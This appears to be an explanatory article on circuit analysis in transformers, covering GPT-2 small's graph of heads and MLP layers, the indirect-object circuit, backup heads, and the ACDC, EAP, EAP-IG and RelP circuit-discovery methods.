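# Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers in transformers, and why they grow towards the full graph

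## What is the graph of heads and MLP layers in a transformer?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so people can build a transformer without understanding the computation it learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain that computation.

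Researchers often draw the transformer as a graph. The nodes are its attention heads and MLP layers, which do the computing, and the edges are the routes from one node's output to another node's input. A circuit is a part of this graph that its proposers say carries out a single task, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Most circuit research has used GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, which makes its nodes and edges easier to count.

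### Tokens, heads and MLP layers

The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. "The keys on the cabinet" becomes five tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding, and adds a vector from a second table that encodes the token's position. In GPT-2 small, each vector is a list of 768 numbers.

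From here on the model keeps one running vector per token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream, and almost all later circuit work builds on its way of looking at the stream. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by one MLP layer. Each head or MLP layer (a "component") takes the current stream, computes a new vector from it, and adds that vector back in. "Reading" from the stream means multiplying it by a learned matrix, and "writing" to it means adding. A component can't overwrite the stream, but it can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum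 to one.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Take "The keys on the cabinet" again. The model makes its prediction for the next word at the position of "cabinet", where the stream begins with no trace of "keys", yet the verb has to agree with "keys". A head handles this in two halves. First it computes a query vector from the stream at the current position and a key vector from the stream at every position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. Then the head computes a value vector at each position, averages the values according to the weights, and passes the average through an output matrix before adding it to the stream at the current position. In symbols, with Q, K, V and O for the head's four matrices and x for the stream:

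head output at position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ V O), where aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ[ (xᵢ Q) · (xⱼ K) / √d ]

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in GPT-2 small. A head whose query at "cabinet" matches the keys of subject nouns would put nearly all its weight on "keys". If its value and output matrices pass on grammatical number, it would add something like "plural" to the stream at "cabinet". Q and K determine where the head attends, and V and O determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two pairs are separable, so one can study either without the other.

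An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron compares the stream with its own input direction, applies a non-linear function to the result, and adds its own output direction to the stream, scaled by the function's output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) describes a common interpretation in which the input direction detects a pattern and the output direction is what the layer adds when the pattern occurs. In the example, a neuron might respond when the verb for a plural subject is due, and add a vector that raises the logit of "are". In the head-level graph, all 3,072 neurons in a layer count as a single node, even if they do very different things.

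### Why every component feeds every later one

Since components only ever add, the stream at any point is a plain sum:

stream = token embedding + position embedding + everything that earlier components wrote

A component in layer 9 multiplies this sum by its own matrices, and multiplication distributes over addition. So the vector that a head wrote in layer 0 reaches layer 9 as a separate term, unchanged by the layers in between. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) states this as an exact identity in which the input of every reader splits into contributions from identifiable writers. Elhage and colleagues use the term "virtual weights" for the product of an early layer's output matrix and a late layer's input matrix. This product acts as a direct connection between the two layers, even when many others separate them. The model's output logits are also a sum with one term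 per component.

Layer normalisation complicates this a little, because it rescales the stream just before each component reads it. The scaling factor depends on the whole sum, so a change in one contribution slightly alters the effect of all the others. Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their equations. Ferrando and colleagues note that the stream can still be split into separate contributions if one treats the scaling factor as a constant.

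The graph is therefore very dense, with an edge from each component to every component after it. If each layer received only the output of the layer just below it, there would be edges only between neighbouring layers. The transformer's edges are set by its architecture before training starts, so they exist whether or not the trained model uses them.

Trained weights narrow the graph somewhat, because some writers and readers are better aligned than others. Wang measured this alignment for every writer matrix W and reader matrix R with a coupling coefficient, C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖‖W‖), which is high when the reader picks up the directions that the writer uses. His procedure selected 1,051 of the 28,512 possible head-to-head channels in GPT-2 small, or 3.7 per cent, but it was designed to find only couplings that are exceptional among trained pairs at the same distance. When Wang instead compared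 the 28,512 channels with randomly oriented ones, about 47 per cent coupled more strongly than chance. The weights also show only which channels are open, not whether a given prompt sends anything through them, so a researcher who wants the edges behind one task still has to run the model and intervene on it.

### Counting the edges of GPT-2 small

The graph has 158 nodes: the embedding (token and position together), 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the output. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no edges connect them. The MLP layer comes after the heads in its layer and can take their outputs as input.

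With the layers numbered from 0 to 11, a head in layer 0 can read only the embedding. Each earlier layer adds thirteen sources (twelve heads and an MLP layer), so a head in layer ℓ has 1 + 13ℓ sources, and a head in layer 11 has 144. Summing 1 + 13ℓ over the twelve layers gives 12 + 13 × 66 = 870. Each layer has twelve heads, so 870 × 12 = 10,440 edges run into heads.

Most researchers give each head three inputs, because the stream enters a head separately through the query, the key and the value, and an earlier component may matter to only one of them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example prompt "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which a model can correctly continue with "ley" using two heads. An early head copies to each position some information about the token just before it, so the position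 of the first "ley" records that "Durs" came before it. At the second "Durs", a later head forms a query that matches this record, so it attends to the first "ley" and copies it. The early head affects the later one through the key, which would be hidden if the graph had only a single edge into the later head as a whole.

Counting each head's three inputs separately triples the number of edges into heads from 10,440 to 31,320. The MLP in layer ℓ has 13(ℓ + 1) sources, for a total of 13 × 78 = 1,014 over twelve layers. The output has another 157 sources, which are the embedding and all 156 components.

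| Receiving nodes | One input per head | Separate query, key and value |
|---|---|---|
| 144 attention heads | 10,440 | 31,320 |
| 12 MLP layers | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Output | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 11,611 | 32,491 |

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports the larger total, which other papers round to 32,000. Almost nine tenths of these edges run from one head to another. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses the same graph and notes that its level of detail is a modelling choice. Conmy and colleagues make this choice part of the research workflow they describe, in which the analyst decides what counts as a node before searching for a circuit. A node can be a head, a head's query, key and value, a single neuron, or any of these at a single token position.

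*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives each component a separate copy at every token position, so a circuit can include a head at one position and leave it out at the next. For a sixteen-token prompt, GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges become 16 × 32,491, or about 520,000, not counting the links through which a head at one position uses keys and values from others.

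Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, treat heads as edges instead of nodes. Their nodes are the states of the residual stream at each position, and each head has one edge for every pair of positions it can connect. Under this scheme, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges when it processes 100 tokens. A graph can also show every complete path from input to output separately, a view that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call "treeified". Each layer of GPT-2 small multiplies the number of paths by 26, because a path can go through one of the twelve heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP layer or skip it. Twelve layers therefore give about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths, even with one input per head. Miller and colleagues set aside experiments on this version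 because they consider them often intractable.

All these graphs describe the same computation, so a statement like "the circuit contains one per cent of the edges" means little unless we know which graph it refers to. The graph in the table is the head-level graph, which is called the full graph when all its edges are present.

### Circuits and how researchers test them

A circuit is a subgraph of the head-level graph, running from the embedding to the output, that is supposed to account for the model's behaviour on some task. To find or check one, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible but have different right answers. The clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". Researchers often measure how well the model does by the logit difference, which is the logit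 of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. For the clean prompt, this is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". It is positive when the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", and it doesn't depend on the logits of any other words.

The basic experiment is patching. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every component's output. Then she runs it on the clean prompt, replaces one component's output with the stored one, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and checks the logit difference. If it drops sharply, that component carried information that distinguishes "keys" from "key". If it doesn't change, the component may still do something that both prompts need equally, such as establishing that a verb comes next. The results of patching therefore depend on the pair of prompts.

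Patching a node changes what every later component receives from it, while patching an edge changes what only one of them receives. An ordinary transformer has no place to patch a single edge, because all the earlier outputs have been summed into one vector by the time a component reads the stream. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) replaces this running sum with a list of all earlier outputs, so that each component can read its own sum, with some outputs taken from the clean run and others from the corrupted one.

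Ablation means removing a component's contribution, usually in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt, often the corrupted one, and is the same operation as patching. Miller and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component that may never output anything near it, so zero ablation can push the model into states it never normally reaches and break it for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to the model's usual range, but they remove less, because they keep whatever is constant across the prompts.

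Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. In the version of Hanna and colleagues, the model runs on the clean prompt, but each edge outside the circuit delivers its value from the corrupted run. Write b for the full model's logit difference on the clean prompt, b′ for the same quantity on the corrupted prompt, and m for the result with only the circuit intact. The score is

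faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Suppose the full model gives "are" a lead of 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and the circuit alone gives it a lead of 2. Then the score is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. A circuit with no edges scores 0 and the full graph scores 1. The score can exceed 1 because some components reduce the right answer's lead, and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model.

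Miller and colleagues describe another definition, logit difference recovered, which divides m by b and would give 67 per cent instead of 80 for the same numbers. Khadka compares the full probability distributions over the next token, so changes in the probabilities of words other than the two candidates also affect his score. Miller and colleagues found that apparently minor choices in the ablation can change a circuit's score substantially.

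To measure necessity, the researcher does the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. A drop in performance is not enough to show necessity, because removing any large set of components does some damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare the circuit with a random set from outside it that has the same number of heads and the same number of MLP layers. They take the model's accuracy without the random set, subtract its accuracy without the circuit, and divide the result by its accuracy when intact. If a model scores 90 per cent intact, 80 per cent without the random set and 35 per cent without the circuit, the necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5.

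Wang gave GPT-2 small a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Freezing a group of thirty heads at their average values destroyed 94.7 per cent of this gain. As a control, he froze random groups with the same number of heads from each layer, which destroyed a median of 1.9 per cent. Freezing only the five heads that earlier tests would have singled out as responsible for the copying destroyed 60.8 per cent, so a short list of the obvious heads can miss much of what the model uses.

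Adding more components is an easy way to guard against such omissions, and neither faithfulness nor the drop in performance under ablation penalises it. The full graph reproduces the model perfectly, and ablating all of it destroys the model's performance. So a good circuit also has to be simple, as Miller and colleagues observe. When Conmy and colleagues ran their search algorithm on a task where GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), it kept 68 of some 32,000 edges. The result is informative because the algorithm discarded the other 99.8 per cent as unnecessary for choosing a later year. The full graph doesn't separate necessary edges from unnecessary ones. Its 32,491 edges follow from the number of layers and heads, so they are the same in a trained GPT-2 small as in one with random weights. If a task, or the model's output as a whole, turns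 out to need nearly all of them, it is unclear what anyone learns by drawing the graph.

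## How was a circuit of attention heads first worked out by hand?

A reader expects the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to continue with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes such sentences correctly, working back from the output to the first layer. They chose this task, called indirect object identification, because a simple rule solves it: the answer is the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Researchers often use their result to test later algorithms for finding circuits.

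They filled fifteen sentence templates with names from a list of 100. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such prompts. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. For the corrupted prompts, they put three unrelated names in the same template, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name is repeated, so the rule no longer gives an answer.

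### Path patching

Ordinary patching shows that a head matters without showing which later components it acts through. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure the effect of one head (the sender) on one particular input of another (the receiver). Suppose the question is whether head 8.6, meaning head 6 in layer 8, affects where head 9.9 attends. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and store the output of every head.
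2. Run the clean prompt again with every head held at its clean output, except 8.6, which contributes its corrupted output. The MLP layers recompute as usual. Store the query that 9.9 would form from this altered stream.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, give 9.9 the stored query, let everything after it recompute, and read the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every path from head 8.6 to head 9.9 that passes through a third head. Paths through MLP layers stay open, so the measured effect includes both the direct edge between the two heads and any paths through the MLP layers between them. When the receiver is the model's output, the second run is enough to measure the effect. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

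### From the output back to the names

Wang and colleagues began with the output, patching each head in turn as the sender at the last token, "to". Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. On average, these three heads put 59 per cent of their attention on "Mary". To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, they passed the stream at a name through each head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

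Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference instead. These negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedging protects the model from being confidently wrong.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". When they used the name movers' queries as the receiver, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. From "to", these heads attend mostly to the second "John". Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so they are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

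These heads could be passing on the name "John", the position of the first "John", or both. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from prompts with other names, or with the names in a different order. The resulting logit differences roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if the information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name, and the name variable is 0 if the name is unrelated. Position therefore matters more than twice as much. With both inverted, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, and the model chose "John".

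The S-inhibition heads get the position from heads that act at the second "John". Two of these, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to the first "John". Two others, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the token after it, "went". These two are induction heads, the type that completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". They rely on heads 2.2 and 4.11, which record at "went" that the previous token was "John". In this task the induction heads supply a pointer to the first "John" rather than a copied token, though Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, have weaker versions of the same attention patterns and act mainly through the S-inhibition heads' keys.

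| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
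| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Raise the logit of "Mary" when the name movers are gone |

The algorithm detects the repeated name, directs attention away from it, and copies the remaining name. This suggests that repeating the other name as well could fool the model. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model's rate of choosing the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

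### Three tests

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over corrupted prompts from the same template. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit doesn't use them. The circuit alone gave a logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so its faithfulness, measured as the share of the logit difference recovered, was 87 per cent.

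A smaller circuit of thirteen heads did better on this test, coming within 0.1 of the full model. It left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three weaker heads. These make up half of the 26 heads but add nothing to faithfulness, so the case for including them depends on the other two tests.

The second test, completeness, checks whether the circuit and the full model still agree after both lose the same heads. If a model had two separate mechanisms that could each do the task alone, a circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removed that mechanism from both, the circuit would fail and the model would still do the task. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes, the thirteen-head circuit matched the model poorly, while the 26-head circuit stayed close to it. They then searched for the sets whose removal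 caused the largest gap between the 26-head circuit and the model, building each set one head at a time. The worst set they found produced a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several classes, such as 9.6 and 9.9 with 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. So something outside the 26 heads also contributes to the task, and they did not identify it.

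The third test is minimality. A head passes if there is some set of other heads whose removal makes removing that head matter too. All 26 passed, with effects of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference. This is a low bar, which head 9.0 cleared because removing it lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 once the name movers and negative heads were gone. The test also ignores the direction of the change, so head 9.6 passed even though removing it after 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

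The list of heads is also specific to one trained model. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower question about the same task. They measured how many heads' outputs at the last token must be replaced with those from a second prompt before the model gives the second prompt's answer at least 90 per cent of the time. GPT-2 small needed three. Five models with the same architecture but different random starting weights needed two each. In ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, the number ranged from one to five, though all ten were at least 91 per cent accurate.

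### The MLP layers that stayed in

In all three tests, Wang and colleagues left all twelve MLP layers running at every token position, whether the circuit had 26 heads or 13. In separate experiments, removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing either the first alone or the other eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The task therefore depends on the MLP layers, but the circuit doesn't explain what they contribute.

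The MLP layers also make the circuit larger than its list of heads suggests. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1 per cent, but this counts each head separately at each token position and leaves out the MLP layers. The 26 heads are 18 per cent of the model's 144. With the embedding, the output and the twelve MLP layers, the circuit has 40 of the 158 nodes in the head-level graph. The tests removed nodes, not individual edges, so every edge between two remaining nodes stayed. The circuit therefore has 1,770 of the 32,491 edges, or 5.4 per cent, if a head counts as present wherever it acts. Without the MLP layers it would have 990.

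### Backup heads

To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. When they repeated the path patching in the ablated model, they found other heads raising the logit of "Mary" in their place. They picked the eight strongest that weren't already in another class and called them backup name movers. Of the negative heads, 11.10 now lowered the logit of "Mary" by less, and 10.7 raised it.

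This makes ablation results hard to interpret. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the backup heads make up for most of the loss. Ablating a backup head while the name movers are intact also changes little, because that head was contributing little. A researcher who tests components one at a time may therefore think both kinds of head are unimportant and leave them out of the circuit.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so would reward a model for having spares. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated whole attention layers in the middle of that model, later layers compensated for about 70 per cent of what was lost. Rushing and Nanda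 (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families also compensate for single ablated heads on ordinary text, but only partially and by an amount that varies greatly from one token to the next. They attribute perhaps 30 per cent of this compensation to layer normalisation. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, and the normalisation's rescaling then amplifies what is left.

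McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Copy Suppression* that the two negative heads account for 39 per cent of the compensation on this task in GPT-2 small. They showed that one of these heads, 10.7, attends to a name that earlier components are already predicting and lowers its logit. Removing the name movers weakens that prediction, so the head lowers the logit less. The backup heads compensate by attending more to a name when the name movers aren't copying it.

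On this account, backup heads need not "switch on" at all. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested the idea by gradually shifting the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 towards their values on a prompt with the names swapped. If a head switches on, its response should stay flat up to some threshold and then rise. Of the ten later heads they tested, seven changed in proportion to the shift, all in the opposite direction to the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the name movers already suppress these heads in the intact model, and that ablation removes that suppression. The evidence is strongest for 10.7, whose response was seven times as large as the next largest. It is weaker for the backup heads, because their responses were small and two of the seven heads no longer passed the test for proportionality when Ahmad and colleagues left the unmodified model out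 of the fit.

### The same method in a model 600 times larger

GPT-2 small has about 117 million parameters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the method on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads. They used multiple-choice questions and studied only how the model converts the right answer into its letter, A, B, C or D. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla picked the right letter 26 per cent of the time, about as often as by chance.

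They too started from the output. For each head and MLP layer, they calculated how much its output directly raised the logit of the correct letter relative to the other three. Of the 5,200 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. Patching all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question. The "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the correct letter and copy it, were the most informative. Using path patching to go one step further back, they found "content gatherer" heads, which attend to the text of the correct answer and shape the correct letter heads' queries.

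These 45 components are only a cross-section of the circuit, not a full subgraph from input to output, because their patched outputs came from a run in which earlier components had already computed the answer. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the patching method. They left most of the earlier part of the circuit unmapped, including how the model gathers the text of each option and recognises the right one.

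Lieberum and colleagues' account of the correct letter heads was also incomplete. They could compress each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting its performance on ordinary questions, and these dimensions seemed to encode an item's place in a list. If they encoded only that, the compressed heads should work equally well with other labels. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. They also could not explain some other results. For example, on questions where B was correct, patching almost any of the 45 components individually made the model less likely to answer B. They describe the manual work as very labour-intensive and recommend automating as much of it as possible.

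## How do algorithms find these circuits?

GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges allow 2^32,491 different subgraphs, far too many to test. Even patching every edge once is slow, because each edge needs its own run of the model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes exact patching only for GPT-2, with 200 prompts per circuit instead of the usual 600, and omits it for larger models, which have around a million edges. Discovery algorithms therefore take shortcuts. Some remove edges in a fixed order and never revisit an edge, some estimate the effects of all edges at once, and some train an adjustable switch for every edge.

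### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, follows the route that Wang and colleagues took by hand, from the output back to the embedding. It usually measures damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full model gives each possible next token w the probability p(w), and the circuit gives it q(w), then

KL = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) ), summed over the vocabulary

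This is zero when the two agree on every token, and it grows as they drift apart. The analyst picks a threshold τ, and the search runs like this:

1. Start with the full graph, in which every edge carries its clean value.
2. At the output node, switch one incoming edge to its corrupted value, run the model and compute the KL divergence.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than τ since the last accepted removal, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
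4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node back, and continue until the embedding.

The search runs the model at most once per edge, each time on the whole batch of prompts. It can skip many of these runs, because a node that has lost all its outgoing edges can't affect the output, so its incoming edges don't need testing. One search on the indirect-object task, which treated each head as having a single input, took eight minutes on one data-centre GPU. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

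For the greater-than task ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), the corrupted prompts change the last two digits of the starting year to "01", so that almost any ending is a later year. Other researchers had already traced a circuit for this task by hand, which Conmy and colleagues wrote out as 262 edges. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which are among those 262, and they include all five types of component in the manual circuit. The 68 edges run from the first MLP layer through heads in the middle layers to the late MLP layers, which raise the logits of later years.

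On the indirect-object task, ACDC kept nine heads at a threshold of 0.0575. All nine are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues found, and they are enough to do the task. But the search used only 50 prompts from one template, and it missed the negative name movers. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to about 0.004, the search kept 443 edges, including some from both negative name movers. It also kept heads that are not among the 26, such as 9.2 and 11.11. These may be false positives, or Wang and colleagues may have missed them, since their own completeness test showed that their circuit was incomplete.

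Results also depend on the measure of damage. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separates the edges of the manual circuits from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With KL divergence, it scored 0.87 on the indirect-object task and 0.85 on greater-than. With each task's own measure, the scores fell to 0.59 (using the logit difference) and 0.46 (using the difference in probability between later and earlier years). A search that aims only to keep the logit difference high will discard every edge that lowers it, including those of the negative heads. Some circuits found this way had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

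The order of removal causes a different kind of error. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with two heads that each output 1, and an MLP layer that computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

from their outputs x and y, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The result is 1 if either head is on, which makes the MLP layer an OR gate. ACDC tests one head first, finds that its removal changes nothing, and drops it. The other head is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. The finished circuit contains one head of the two, and which one depends only on the order of the tests. Backup heads in GPT-2 small pose a similar problem.

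The threshold also limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. At τ = 0.002, a thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.001 all pass, and together they raise it by 1.

### Estimating all edges from gradients

Neel Nanda proposed a much cheaper approximation of patching, called attribution patching, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to every edge of the graph. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), relies on the gradient, which records how fast the logit difference changes when one nudges each number in a node's input. A backward pass, the same operation that training uses, computes the gradients for all nodes together. For an edge from sender u to receiver v, the score is

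score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

Here zᵤ is the sender's output on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the logit difference M with respect to the receiver's input, taken on the clean prompt. The score predicts how much patching that edge alone would change M.

The whole calculation takes one forward pass on the corrupted prompt, and one forward and one backward pass on the clean prompt. In GPT-2 small, this gives 157 output differences, one for each sender, and 445 gradients, one for each place where a node can receive input. Each of the 32,491 scores is the product of one difference and one gradient.

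Syed and colleagues ranked edges by the size of their EAP scores and compared the rankings with manual circuits for three tasks: indirect objects, greater-than, and completing argument names in Python documentation. EAP matched the manual circuit better than ACDC on two of the three. This is surprising because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC carries out. On the Python task the approximation was poor, as EAP's scores accounted for only 27 per cent of the variance in the true patching effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which worked better than EAP alone on the Python task.

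A circuit can closely match a manual circuit and still not work. For the indirect-object task, Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90 per cent of the manual circuit's nodes had zero faithfulness.

### When the gradient is flat

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the clean prompt. Take an edge with made-up numbers, whose sender outputs just two: (4, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 3) on the corrupted one. The difference is (−4, 2). Suppose the logit difference depends on these two numbers, x and y, as

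M = min(x, 2) − 0.25y + a constant

so that a higher x helps, but only up to 2. Patching this edge removes 2 through x and another 0.5 through y, so the true effect is −2.5. But at x = 4 a small nudge to x changes nothing. The gradient is therefore (0, −0.25), and EAP gives the edge a score of −4 × 0 + 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5. It misses four fifths of the effect.

The OR gate is flat in the same way, because when both heads are on, a small change to either leaves the output at 1. Conmy and colleagues tested a gradient-based score on it and recovered neither head. KL divergence is an even worse metric for EAP, because it is zero, its lowest possible value, on the unmodified clean run. All its gradients are therefore zero, and so are the scores.

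Hanna and colleagues' answer is EAP-IG, which adds a technique called integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, computes the gradient at each step, and uses the average:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′), for k = 1 to m

where e and e′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. In the example, assume that the edge's value moves in a straight line along with the blend. With five steps, x takes the values 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, an average of 0.4, so the score is −4 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −2.1. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough, which makes EAP-IG about five times as expensive as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, because the blended prompts have non-zero gradients.

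On each of six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was about 0.1 on greater-than and at least 0.2 on naming the country of a given capital. On subject–verb agreement, the "keys on the cabinet" task, EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer, which the other methods scored highly.

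EAP-IG can still fall short of true patching. On the indirect-object task, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from true patching scores quickly passed 0.8. The blending may also matter less than it seems. When Hanna and colleagues averaged the gradients on just the clean and corrupted prompts, with nothing in between, EAP-IG beat this only on subject–verb agreement. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line with a path that adjusts to the gradients, to avoid taking steps in flat regions.

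Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the single backward pass and changes what it computes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs, layer by layer. For a transformer, the rules mostly amount to treating certain quantities as constants during the backward pass:

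- the attention weights, so that a head becomes a fixed weighted average;
- the scaling factor of layer normalisation;
- the ratio of output to input in each neuron's non-linear function.

The last rule directly handles flat regions. At x = 4, min(x, 2) outputs 2, which is half its input, so the rule uses 0.5 instead of the gradient, which is 0.

| Method | Slope used for x | Score of the edge |
|---|---|---|
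| True patching | none | −2.5 |
| EAP | 0 | −0.5 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 0.4 | −2.1 |
| Average of clean and corrupted gradients | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| RelP's rule | 0.5 | −2.5 |

The last two rows are exact only because of the numbers chosen. If the corrupted value of x were 1 instead of 0, the true effect would be −1.5 and both methods would give −2.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's scores with true patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with true patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. These tests scored whole components and positions in the residual stream, not edges, so they don't show how good RelP's circuits are at the edge level. RelP also needs someone to choose suitable rules for each architecture, whereas gradients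 work on any model without this step.

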